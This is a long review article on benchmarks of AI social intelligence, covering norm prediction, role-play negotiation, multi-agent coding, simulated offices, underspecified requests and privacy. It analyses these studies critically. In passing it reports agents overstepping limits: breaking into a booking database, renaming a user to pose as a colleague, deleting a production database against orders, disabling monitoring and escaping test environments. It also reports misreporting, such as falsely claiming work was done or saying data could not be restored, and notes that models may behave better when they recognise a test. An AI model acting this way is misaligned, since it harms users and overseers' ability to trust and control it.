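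| Model | Average error, in points | Share of people it beat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

Unlike people, the models could answer in decimals, but rounding their answers to whole numbers made little difference. After rounding, even Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96% of people.

The comparison is less fair than it looks, because the people weren't trying to predict the average. They gave their own ratings, and the researchers measured how far these were from everyone else's. A woman who knew every average exactly would still do worse than all four models if her own opinions differed from those averages by a mean of one point. Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate appropriateness, they mostly report what they think their society accepts, not what they personally like. That is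 partly convincing, since someone who enjoys singing on the bus probably knows that others don't. Strimling and colleagues suggest having people predict the average too, which is the obvious way to settle the question.

Even so, an average error of less than one point on a ten-point scale is impressive for something people rarely write down. It supports the optimists' idea that a model can learn a lot about social life from text.

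Different models tended to make the same remaining errors. People rated reading in church as fairly appropriate, at about 6.5, perhaps because they were thinking of hymns and scripture. GPT-4.5 gave it 2.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 about 2.4. All four models rated mumbling at the cinema too low, though it is probably the politest way to speak there, and rated kissing too high. A company that had several models vote on what was appropriate would miss many of these mistakes.

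### What happens after someone breaks a norm

A person can know that an act is rude without knowing how others will react. In an American study reported in *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), 871 people judged 450 breaches of social norms, most taken from real situations described on Reddit. An example might be a colleague who takes credit for someone else's work. The participants predicted what family and close friends, acquaintances, and strangers would do about each breach. They expected family and close friends to do nothing 22% of the time and strangers to do nothing 60% of the time.

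Rai and colleagues gave the same questions to six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models predicted much more gossip and confrontation than people did. When asked what observers *should* do, the models moved from gossip towards confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. The three leading models correctly predicted that strangers more often stay out of it, but the six models overall were least accurate about strangers.

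The survey recorded how people expected others to react, not how anyone actually reacted. Rai and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how harshly others will react, so the models may be even further from actual reactions than from the survey answers. Someone who asked a model how friends would take an awkward confession could end up more worried than necessary. The researchers suspect that the training text contains more outrage than everyday tolerance, which seems plausible, since few people write about the times they let something go.

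### Norms in other countries

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, three of the researchers from the American norms study, later tested whether models know how norms differ between countries (*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, 2026). They used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, and asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict each society's average.

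The models' predictions made societies look far too similar, with a spread between societies only 43% to 49% as large as the real one. The models were also poor at predicting which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. For a typical scenario, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was only 0.23 to 0.33. The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences over things they consider vulgar.

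Asking in the local language helped a little, but none of the models reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic. When the researchers named no country, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their predictions for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States came second. These ratings weren't especially close to what Americans had said in the survey.

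In a typical society, about 70% of the survey's respondents were students, and the samples weren't nationally representative. But telling GPT-5 to predict students' answers barely improved its results. Most of the models also ran with little or no reasoning, so they might do better with more. Even so, a company with customers in Algiers shouldn't be reassured by a model's high score for predicting American averages.

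### A broader test, set in China

Most of these tests measure one ability at a time. Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, tried to cover social intelligence as a whole, with 137 questions in 11 areas, from noticing social cues to moral judgement. They consulted 23 experts on what to include. Two researchers wrote the questions, using Chinese settings, and 12 other evaluators checked them over three rounds.

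Each question describes a situation and offers three responses to rank from best to worst. An answer counts only if the whole order matches the experts' order, so guessing would score about 17%. Ranking can expose mistakes that asking only for the best response would miss. In one question about a first meeting, everyone chose the same best response. Another option was to bow at 180 degrees, which ten of the 14 people ranked last. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked it second every time, and GPT-5.5's explanation called the bow polite.

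Five models averaged 75.1% and the 14 people averaged 70.4%. The models' scores ranged from 71.1% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 78.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Their biggest leads over the people were in social responsibility (90% to 73%), which includes protecting private information, and in keeping a consistent role and personality (72% to 58%).

Fourteen people are too few to represent Chinese adults, and all of them had at least an undergraduate education. Their scores varied little, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. On a test of 137 questions, luck alone could produce that much variation among people of equal ability, so there is no sign in this group that a higher score means better social skills. The statistics also overstate the certainty of the models' lead, because Qi and colleagues count three runs of each of the five models as 15 separate models.

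The answer key is also a problem, because a person who disagrees with the experts about the second-best thing to say to an upset friend may be wrong, or may have friends who prefer different replies. The people matched the experts' complete ranking only 70% of the time. A model that matches it more often may understand social life better than they do, or it may have learned from the same kind of psychology writing as the experts. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, but asking the people in each situation which reply they would have wanted would help.

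Contamination could also have raised the models' scores. Qi and colleagues adapted about two thirds of the questions from existing tests and psychology experiments, some of which the models may have seen in training. In the seven areas where at least two thirds of the questions were adapted, the models averaged 82% and people averaged 74%. In the other four areas, both averaged 63%. Contamination could explain this pattern, but so could differences in the abilities each area tests. Giving models and people new questions in all 11 areas would be a better test for contamination.

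In Qi and colleagues' results, people did clearly better than the models only on communication, 51.8% to 42.8%. It was also every model's worst area. The researchers trace the gap mainly to conversations with several turns, body language, and keeping in step with the other person's mood and rhythm. Gemini and GPT-5.5, the two best models overall, did worst on communication, while Claude, the worst overall, did best. The researchers conclude that communication may be a fairly separate skill that current ways of improving models don't reliably help.

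That conclusion rests on 12 questions. A gap of nine points is about one question in 12, and the gap between Claude and GPT-5.5 is less than two. Individual skills within communication depend on even fewer questions, which is probably why Claude got every question about longer conversations right while the Chinese model Qwen3.6-plus got every one wrong. The people tested also did worst on communication, and the evaluators gave its questions the lowest marks for clear wording and a dependable answer, so some of the difficulty may come from the questions.

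When the researchers repeated the communication questions three times, a model was either always right or always wrong in 78% of cases. They take this as evidence that the mistakes are systematic, but they had turned off the models' random choice among likely next words, which makes repeated answers more alike and so weakens the evidence.

### Predicting people and adapting to them

Riemer and colleagues have a more basic objection to written tests. If a person can predict what someone else will do, we usually assume she will use the prediction when deciding how to act. They argue that we shouldn't assume this about a language model. They call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind.

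To separate the two, they had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win earned one point, a tie earned nothing and a loss cost a point. They measured how far a player fell short of the best possible score, a quantity called regret. Per round, it is

regret = (1/T) × Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ),

where *T* is the number of rounds, *r*\*ₜ is the score of the best possible player in round *t* and *r*ₜ is the player's own. Against an opponent that always plays rock, the best player always plays paper and earns one point a round. Someone who moves at random earns nothing on average, so the regret is 1.

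| Player | Opponent's moves it predicted | Actual regret | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller, 32B version) | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama-2 predicted its opponent's moves very well but played only a little better than at random. Giving a model the right prediction didn't solve the problem, since Llama-3 70B still had a regret of 0.24 when the researchers told it what its opponent was about to do.

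These models are old, and rock, paper, scissors is very different from ordinary social life. But GPT-4o and GPT-5 showed a similar weakness on the stories about Mary and the others: they could identify what a person knew but then failed to use that information. The *Agentic Large Language Models* review calls this the knowing–doing gap.

The gap may not be specifically social, since models also fail at tasks that involve nobody else. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes an entry in Google DeepMind's 2026 contest for new tests, in which models play simple games about managing resources. The entry won the track for planning and other executive functions, which was separate from the track for social cognition. In a game with no other players, Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, spent five days building a farm that could no longer be ready in time.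 It wrote that this was a critical mistake, then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

DeepSeek-R1, which was trained in reasoning, had the opposite problem. It played almost perfectly against an opponent that never changed its move, but it predicted that opponent's moves much less well than Llama-2 did, so a test of prediction alone would have underestimated it. It was less reliable against tit-for-tat opponents, which responded to what it had just done. It did very well against them in a game where both players gain by coordinating, but its regret rose to 0.91 in rock, paper, scissors, and it did far worse than the simple program in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player is tempted to betray the other. People in conversation are more like the tit-for-tat opponents, since what they say next depends on what the model has just said.

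## How models do in live social interaction

A written question stays the same whatever the model answers, so to test how a model handles people's reactions, researchers have to let it interact with somebody. They then need a fair way to judge the interaction.

### Haggling over a chair

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test in which two players, each a person or a language model, act out a short scene. Each player gets a character, with a job, a personality and a secret, and a goal hidden from the other player. In one scene, a man is selling an antique chair for $100. The buyer wants to pay $80 and the seller wants to get $90. Players whose characters are friends can see each other's whole profile except the secret, while strangers see nothing. The players take turns to speak, gesture, act, stay silent or leave, for up to 20 turns.

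A judge then scores each player on seven scales. The judge gives 0 to 10 points each for reaching the goal, being believable and learning something new, and −5 to 5 each for the relationship and for financial gain or loss. Players can also lose up to 10 points each for revealing secrets and breaking social rules, but can't gain any on those two scales. No price satisfies both the buyer and the seller, so at least one of them must fall short of their goal, however skilled they are.

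In 20 hard scenes, GPT-4 averaged 4.85 for reaching its goal when it played with people, who averaged 5.95. GPT-4 used about 45 words a turn, compared with about 17 for people. When it had a target price of $454, it sometimes opened with exactly that offer, so any bargaining could only raise the price above its target. People opened at $400. When two characters had to agree on music, GPT-4 tended to suggest that each pick a few songs, while people held out for their own choice.

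Zhou and colleagues chose those 20 scenes because they were the hardest for GPT-4, which probably exaggerates the gap. Holding out for your own music also raises your goal score, but a friend might prefer the compromise. GPT-4's relationship scores were about the same as people's.

A player's score also depends on its partner. In one scene, GPT-4 kept asking whether the other character knew any of its friends, Llama-2 kept failing to answer, and both failed. *SocialRL* (2026) reports that on SOTOPIA's hard scenes, GPT-5.5 scored 8.77 for achieving its goals with a small Qwen3 model as its partner, but 6.95 with a copy of itself. On a different set of SOTOPIA scenes, GPT-5.5 did best with a copy of itself (79%) and worst with the smallest partner (57%). The players' goals conflict more in the hard scenes, so a skilled partner is probably a tougher opponent there but a help in friendlier scenes.

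### Good analysis, weaker replies

*SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) uses 2,221 real conversations from a Chinese social networking app, whereas SOTOPIA's scenes are invented. Each conversation ends with a message that is hard to answer, such as a hint, a sarcastic remark or a test of commitment. The model writes the user's next reply and also analyses what the other person wants and why, how they feel, and what the reply should achieve and how.

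Three graduate students scored eight models on 312 of these conversations, giving 0, 5 or 10 points for each part. They also scored a human expert, a graduate student with a background in psychology. The table shows one average for the three scores on understanding the other person and another for the two scores on planning a reply.

| | Understanding | Planning | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
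| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.4 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 6.3 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Human expert | 6.0 | 7.4 | 6.4 |

Several models easily beat the expert at understanding, but none matched the expert's replies. Part of the models' lead may come from the scoring, which gave full marks only for deep analysis, because the models wrote longer and more detailed analyses than the expert did. The scoring of replies also favours a particular style, since a reply earned 10 points only if it took control of the conversation and showed some charm. A kind but modest answer would get 5. Gemini's replies scored half a point below those of the only expert, and that gap could easily disappear if somebody else wrote the human replies.

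Huang and colleagues also conclude that writing out an analysis first makes replies worse, but their evidence is mixed. The annotators more often preferred the replies written without an analysis, for all eight models and for the human expert. But three of the models, including GPT-4o, had higher average scores when they wrote the analysis first. The annotators had to pick a winner even when two replies had equal scores, which may explain why the preferences and the scores differ.

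### What 17,676 votes show

*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected human judgements on a much larger scale. A language model wrote 5,702 scenes from combinations of features, such as the type of relationship, whether the characters' interests clash and how formal the setting is. Automatic rules and human reviewers then removed trivial, extreme or implausible scenes.

In one scene, Alex, whose company has just raised money, meets his former colleague Jamie for coffee. Jamie's department is losing people, and he mentions that he has worked three weekends in a row. The model sets out what the characters feel, want, know and believe, and then writes what Alex does and says next.

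For each scene, at least three annotators compared answers from two unnamed models. They picked the better one or marked both as good or both as poor, and explained why. Wang and colleagues used the 17,676 votes to rank 15 models with Elo ratings, the system chess players use. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁) / 400))

of their contests, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64%. GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao-Seed-1.8 came top with similar ratings, and small models such as gpt-oss-20b came last.

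Wang and colleagues grouped the annotators' comments and found that six of the ten most common groups were about behaviour. They conclude that the bottleneck in social intelligence "lies in acting, not understanding". By their account, models noticed social cues but failed to calm a conflict or repair a friendship.

The number of comments is weak evidence for this, because a bad reply may be easier to notice than a bad inference. Comments about understanding were also mostly negative. The instructions mixed understanding with behaviour, since annotators could prefer a correct analysis only if it led to better behaviour. Wang and colleagues used single replies because longer conversations cost more to judge, but one reply gives a model little chance to repair a friendship.

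Other tests support this conclusion using different methods. In SI-Bench, models were better at understanding people than at replying to them. GPT-5 usually identified what Mary didn't know about her crisps but often failed to predict what she would do. These results make a gap between understanding and acting quite likely, at least for models up to early 2026, but they don't show that models' understanding is good enough.

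Wang and colleagues also claim that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal" to problem-solving, meaning that the two are nearly unrelated. They cite two pairs of models that do about equally well on technical tests but had very different social ratings: Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3-Max, and GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Two examples can't establish this. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so even if ten pairs came in the opposite order on a technical test, the rank correlation between the two rankings would still be about 0.8. The rankings also seem to agree in part, since small models came last and a leading OpenAI model came first. A direct test would compare all 15 Elo ratings with scores for general ability. It should also include newer models, because the study has none as recent as GPT-6 Astra.

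The evidence suggests only that technical scores don't reliably predict which of two strong models handles people better. Social rankings also changed with the setting. A model's rank in interactions among friends did little to predict its rank in conflicts, so a company choosing a model to handle complaints should test it on that task.

### Two agents and one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well two agents cooperate when each adds a different feature to its own copy of the same program. The agents can't see each other's changes, but they can exchange messages at any time. Software then merges their work and tests both features. The features are compatible, but the researchers' own solutions for the two features clashed in 77% of the tasks, so the agents usually need to coordinate.

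On the 652 tasks, pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent that had to add both features. On average, pairs had a 30% lower success rate than single agents. Khatua and colleagues call this the "curse of coordination".

Larger groups did even worse. On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. Based on the two-agent result, that alone would lower success to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four, so coordination probably got worse too.

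The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages. The messages reduced clashes between their edits, but the agents completed no more tasks than agents that couldn't communicate. They often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents successfully divided up the lines but never discussed the values their code would use.

Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failures to find the main causes.

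| Cause | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong expectations | 42% | One agent said where it would add some code, and the other carried on as if that code wouldn't exist |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent promised a check at certain lines and reported it done, but the merged program didn't contain it |
| Poor communication | 26% | One agent asked which approach the other preferred and got no answer |

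In the most common failure, the agent had the information but didn't act on it, much as in the stories about Mary. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may contribute, because models learn to treat claims they can't check with caution, and here an agent had to rely on its partner's reports.

No human pairs attempted these tasks. The researchers say that adding people usually helps a human team. But programmers can normally look at each other's work, and two who couldn't might also do worse than one working alone. The results therefore show that these agents coordinate badly in this setup, but not how far they fall short of people.

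Organizing the agents differently can remove the loss. *Relic* (2026) compares three ways of using Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 CooperBench tasks. One agent working alone completed 26, two agents in the original setup completed 13, and two agents in Relic's own system completed 28. The difference between 28 and 26 is too small to show that two agents are better than one, but the result suggests that much of the problem lay in how the agents worked together.

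*TeamBench* (2026), which gives agents separate roles, also found no general penalty for teamwork. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 20 percentage points better in a team than alone. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model, gained only 2.2 points, and GPT-5.4 Mini lost 4.4. Teams seem to help most when a single agent struggles to plan the work. Larger teams can still do worse. In *CoCoBench* (2026), where agents plan physical tasks together, average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four.

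### Colleagues in a simulated company

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on office work, which mixes social tasks with other work. It simulates a small software company with its own websites, files and chat system. Language models play the agent's coworkers, using SOTOPIA's software, and the agent may have to ask them for information missing from its instructions. Most of the scoring is automatic, and agents earn points for completing parts of each task.

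The best model in the paper's revised results, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the 175 tasks. Most models did poorly on tasks that needed the chat system, and some of the mistakes were social. One agent asked a colleague named Alex whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex recommended Chen Xinyi from the frontend team, but the agent never contacted her and decided its task was finished. Another agent couldn't find the person it needed to ask, so it renamed another user to match.

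But models did just as badly with the company's online office software, where an agent could get stuck on a welcome message it couldn't close. So a model may score low on a task that involves colleagues for reasons unrelated to them. Xu et al. also lacked the resources to have people do the tasks, so there is no human score for comparison.

Later tests have extended the idea. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) builds on the same simulated company but gives agents many more tools. *MiniCorp* (2026) places TheAgentCompany among the few earlier tests of running a company rather than producing a single document. In *AutoBuddy* (2026), simulated employees have roles and access rights that change over time, and the agent has to discover what needs doing from their requests and other evidence, which is closer to a real job. Because the tasks differ, these tests can't show whether agents have become better colleagues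 since Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Who decides how it went

Neither SOTOPIA nor SocialArena follows a real relationship to see what happens to it. SOTOPIA's judges estimate the effect on the relationship from the conversation, and SocialArena's annotators judged from a single reply. Suppose the buyer on the patio gets the chair for $80 by implying that the seller cheats his customers. Software could confirm the price and give the buyer a full score for reaching the goal, while people reading the conversation might vote for a more polite buyer who paid $85. Only the seller knows whether he would deal with either of them again.

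Human voters also disagree more than a ranking suggests. In SocialArena, all three annotators agreed on 39% of comparisons and all three disagreed on 8%. Any two therefore agreed about 57% of the time, compared with 25% if they had guessed among the four possible answers. Wang and colleagues found little sign that annotators preferred longer replies, since the winner was longer in only 51% of comparisons.

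Many researchers use model judges because they are much cheaper than human raters. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores for SOTOPIA with human ratings. When models played the characters, the correlation was 0.71 for reaching the goal and 0.56 for the relationship, but only 0.33 for following social rules and 0.22 for keeping secrets. When GPT-4's scores differed from the human ratings, they were more likely to be too high than too low.

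Newer model judges did worse on SocialArena. On 152 comparisons that three experts had labelled and checked, individual human annotators chose the experts' answer 84% of the time. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max did so only 43% to 45% of the time. The models' explanations matched the experts' at most 25% of the time, compared with 76% for people.

The two studies used different measures, so they don't show that model judges have got worse. SOTOPIA's players included some very weak models, and it is easier to tell a failed negotiation from a successful one than to choose between two competent replies. Comparing today's leading models requires the harder choice, and a model's verdict on it is a poor substitute for a person's.

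### Whether newer models do better

SOTOPIA scores from different papers can't show a trend, because researchers have kept changing the test conditions over the three years they have used it. GPT-4 was the judge in 2023, while *One Model, All Roles* (2026) used GPT-5. The hard set grew from 20 tasks to 70 in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026), which pairs models either with themselves or with GPT-4o.

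*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) offers a better comparison because it tests 13 old and new models on the same 240 tasks. These are the results for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Goal (0 to 10) | Believability (0 to 10) | Relationship (−5 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 9.12 | 8.71 | 2.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.61 | 8.63 | 2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.63 | 8.95 | 1.99 |
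| GPT-6 Astra | 9.75 | 9.01 | 2.17 |

The three newer models scored higher than GPT-4o on goals, and Astra fell short of a perfect goal score by less than a third as much as GPT-4o did. But all three scored lower than GPT-4o on relationships. The goal scores are also so close to the maximum that they hardly separate the models. The differences between models were larger when the researchers checked what each conversation had actually achieved.

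Results on CooperBench have risen too. In the previously published results that *Relic* cites, the best pair of equal agents completed 59% of tasks, compared with 25% for GPT-5 in January, although the newer figure excludes broken tasks. But with Claude Opus 4.6, two agents in the original arrangement still completed half as many tasks as one. Scores may therefore be rising mainly because models write better code, with little improvement in how they work with a partner.

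## Understanding what a request leaves unsaid

In one of Schneier and Raghavan's examples, a user asks an agent to book a flight. The airline's website lists the flight as sold out, so the agent breaks into the booking database and forces a reservation. The user never told it not to, and may never learn how it got the seat. By contrast, when two agents work badly together on a program, people can see that the tests fail. Nobody could depend on an agent that booked flights this way, however consistently it did so.

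People leave most of the limits on a request unstated because they expect others to know them. An agent is authorised to do what a person reasonably implies as well as what they state, and requests imply prohibitions in the same way. To be reliable, an agent therefore needs the social understanding to work out both what to do and what to leave alone.

### The Genie coefficient

In July 2026 Schneier and Raghavan proposed a measure of how often agents get this wrong. They call it the Genie coefficient, a pun on the Gini coefficient, which measures income inequality. The new coefficient would measure the gap between what a user asked for and what the agent did.

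Researchers have described two ways an AI agent can fail when a request leaves something unsaid. A Dionysus genie, named after the god who granted King Midas his golden touch, takes the request literally and produces something the user never wanted. If you ask it to deal with spam calls, it may change your phone number. A golem genie, named after the clay guardian of Prague, achieves the right result but does damage along the way. If you ask it for a concert ticket, it may pose as millions of buyers and crowd everyone else out of the online queue. An agent can fail in both ways on the same task.

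Ordinary mistakes, such as giving second-quarter figures to someone who asked for the third quarter, don't count as this kind of failure. Neither does prompt injection, in which an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving. Unexpected actions aren't always failures either. When Willison asked Anthropic's Fable to find the cause of a stray scroll bar, it opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool and set up a local web server. He hadn't asked for any of this, but it found the bug and apparently did no harm.

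Schneier and Raghavan borrow a standard from law to separate surprising behaviour from unacceptable behaviour. They ask whether the agent did what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. People have to judge this, and they won't always agree. Norms also differ between countries, so a benchmark would need judges who know the setting. Using only cases on which nearly all the judges agree would make the scores more trustworthy but leave out many of the requests that are hardest for agents.

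Schneier and Raghavan also want the standard to affect who takes the blame. They argue that if an agent violates the plain meaning of an instruction, the misbehaviour is the agent's and not the user's. A commenter on the essay objected that people who choose a tool they know to be unreliable should be responsible for the results, like a builder who uses substandard steel. The objection seems strongest when a stranger suffers the harm. A company using the agent could owe that person compensation and still have a good complaint against the agent's developer.

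The proposed benchmark would put a trap in each task, such as a shortcut that satisfies the literal request but that a reasonable person would reject. It could also repeat a request in different settings. "Delete the old files" might be harmless on a test server but disastrous in a law firm's archive. The agent would work in an isolated copy of a real system, with real tools it could misuse, and some tasks would be impossible to complete honestly. Evaluators would also run each model in several harnesses to learn which restrictions prevent misbehavior.

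Schneier and Raghavan want the score to reflect an agent's worst behaviour and to weight each failure by the harm it would cause. They give no formula. The choice between average and worst behaviour makes a large difference, because an agent that oversteps on 5% of runs has a 34% chance of doing so at least once in eight.

There seems to be no working version of the benchmark yet, and it would be hard to build safely, since agents got out of test environments and reached real systems in 2026. Another commenter compared the benchmark to leaving a toddler alone with a gun safe to see whether the safe works. A model may also behave better if it recognises that it is being tested, and an obvious trap in the task could give the test away.

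OpenAI already uses something similar to the reasonable-person standard. According to the security company NeuralTrust, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) counts actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. These include deleting cloud data without approval and turning off monitoring. In simulations of OpenAI's own coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol took more of these actions than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI says the rates were low for both. These simulations test for serious oversteps in coding, whereas Schneier and Raghavan want separate tests for law, medicine, finance and other fields.

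### What a clarifying question should cost

An agent could get a perfect Genie score by refusing every task or by asking questions until the user gave up. Schneier and Raghavan therefore say that a benchmark for genie behaviour must also reward finishing the task and penalize taking up the user's time.

The penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose for wrong answers can be extended to cover questions. Suppose a completed task earns one point, a wrong reading of the request loses *w* points, and a question costs *c* points but always settles what the user meant. Asking then earns 1 − *c*, so an agent that is right about the request with probability *p* should ask when

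p < 1 − c / (1 + w).

If a question costs a tenth of what a completed task is worth, the thresholds are:

| Points lost by a wrong reading | Ask if confidence is below |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 9 | 99% |
| 99 | 99.9% |

An agent should guess more freely when it can easily undo the result. An agent that asked 20 questions about every task would lose two points on each task and earn only one point.

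OpenAI gives developers similar advice for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI suggests instructing the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. The model should stop to ask if the scope of the task changes substantially, if something blocks it or if the user has a decision to make, and it should check before doing anything destructive or irreversible. Developers can let it continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer while it waits, so that asking causes less delay.

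Neither the formula nor the instructions help if an agent is wrongly 99.9% sure that "clear my calendar" means deleting every appointment for good.

### When the details arrive later

Sometimes people supply the missing details only as the conversation goes on. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well models handle this. They took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems, and split each one into pieces. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

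In one problem, Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. The simulated user first asked only how long it would be before he was ready. Later turns could reveal that he makes 20 an hour, wants 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably answer three hours. But eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. The model has to revise its first answer when the user adds this fact.

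Laban and colleagues tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations, running each instruction ten times in each format. All 15 models did worse when the instruction arrived in pieces than when they received it all at once, with average scores 39% lower. Information lost in splitting the instructions can explain little of the drop, because models kept about 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces together as a list. Models also had an advantage in the conversations, since they could make several attempts and one right answer was enough.

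The researchers defined a model's aptitude as the 90th percentile of its scores over repeated runs of an instruction, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When instructions came in pieces instead of all at once, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability more than doubled. The more capable models were also more reliable with complete instructions, but all the models were about equally unreliable with instructions in pieces, with an average gap of 50 points between good and bad runs of the same instruction.

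These measures are cruder than they sound because, on four of the six kinds of task, an answer scored either 0 or 100. A model that succeeded on eight runs out of ten would have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, and so would a model that succeeded on two. The results do show that models could often still solve the problem in conversation on some runs, but they are weaker evidence of how often a user would get the right answer.

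Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then stuck too closely to their wrong answers. They also paid more attention to the first and last turns than to those in between. The two models the researchers classed as reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. The reasoning models' replies were about a third longer, which left room for more assumptions.

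The researchers also tried repeating what the user had said. These are average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the model got the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| In pieces | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| In pieces, with everything so far repeated at each turn | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| In pieces, with everything repeated once at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

The final recap helped most, but a harness can't use it in a real conversation without knowing which turn will be the last. Turning off the random choice among likely next words helped much less when the instruction came in pieces than when it came whole, since a small difference in an early reply can change everything that follows. GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 with the whole instruction, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 when it got the pieces one at a time.

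Real users may reveal details less awkwardly than this simulated one, but in a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem. Real users may also change their minds or never mention an important fact, so Laban and colleagues think they probably underestimated the losses. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't measure how GPT-6 Astra would do.

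### Information that suits one person and not another

Suppose you ask an assistant with access to your email to tell a client that Thursday's meeting has moved. The assistant can see from your emails that a colleague is having chemotherapy that day. She told you this so that you could rearrange her work. It would be fine for the assistant to remind you of it, but the client needs only the new date. You wouldn't expect anyone to mention the chemotherapy to the client, so you didn't tell the assistant to leave it out.

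The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this idea contextual integrity. On her account, privacy depends on whether the way information moves fits the setting where someone shared it, so a fact isn't simply public or secret. An assistant that never mentioned anyone's health would get this wrong too, because the person covering for your colleague may need to know how long she will be away.

Early tests found that models often shared too much. In *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023), Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues introduced ConfAIde, a test based on Nissenbaum's idea. In situations where people would have kept information private, GPT-4 revealed it 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57% of the time. Telling the models to protect privacy didn't solve the problem.

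A model may share private information even when it can correctly answer that it shouldn't. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests models with questions about privacy norms and then with tasks such as writing a message. Models did better at answering the questions than at following the norms. Even with instructions to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39%. Those models are now old. Newer models score high on social responsibility, which includes protecting private information, in the Chinese test NICE. But those scores also come from written questions, so they don't show whether a model would protect private information when writing an email for a user.

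### Limits that somebody did state

The Replit case was a different kind of failure because the user had stated the limit. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using Replit's agent to build an application. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted his production database. By Lemkin's account, it then told him he couldn't restore the data, which turned out to be wrong.

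An agent that emails the client news of the chemotherapy may not have realised there was a limit, whereas Replit's agent had its limit in writing. Schneier and Raghavan mention another test in which agents under pressure used tools their instructions had forbidden. Better social understanding might prevent the email, but it wouldn't necessarily make an agent obey a rule it has already read. Permission limits in ordinary software are a surer way to enforce such rules.

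A benchmark could separate failing to infer a limit from disregarding it by giving each task twice, once with the limit unstated and once with it spelled out. Suppose an agent oversteps in 30% of runs when the limit is unstated and 5% when it is stated. Most of the 25-point difference probably comes from failing to infer the limit, but some may not, since a written rule can also remind an agent of something it already knew. Asking the agent separately whether a reasonable user would object, much as Gu and colleagues asked what Mary knew about her crisps, would help show whether it knew about the limit.

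### A new version that overstepped more

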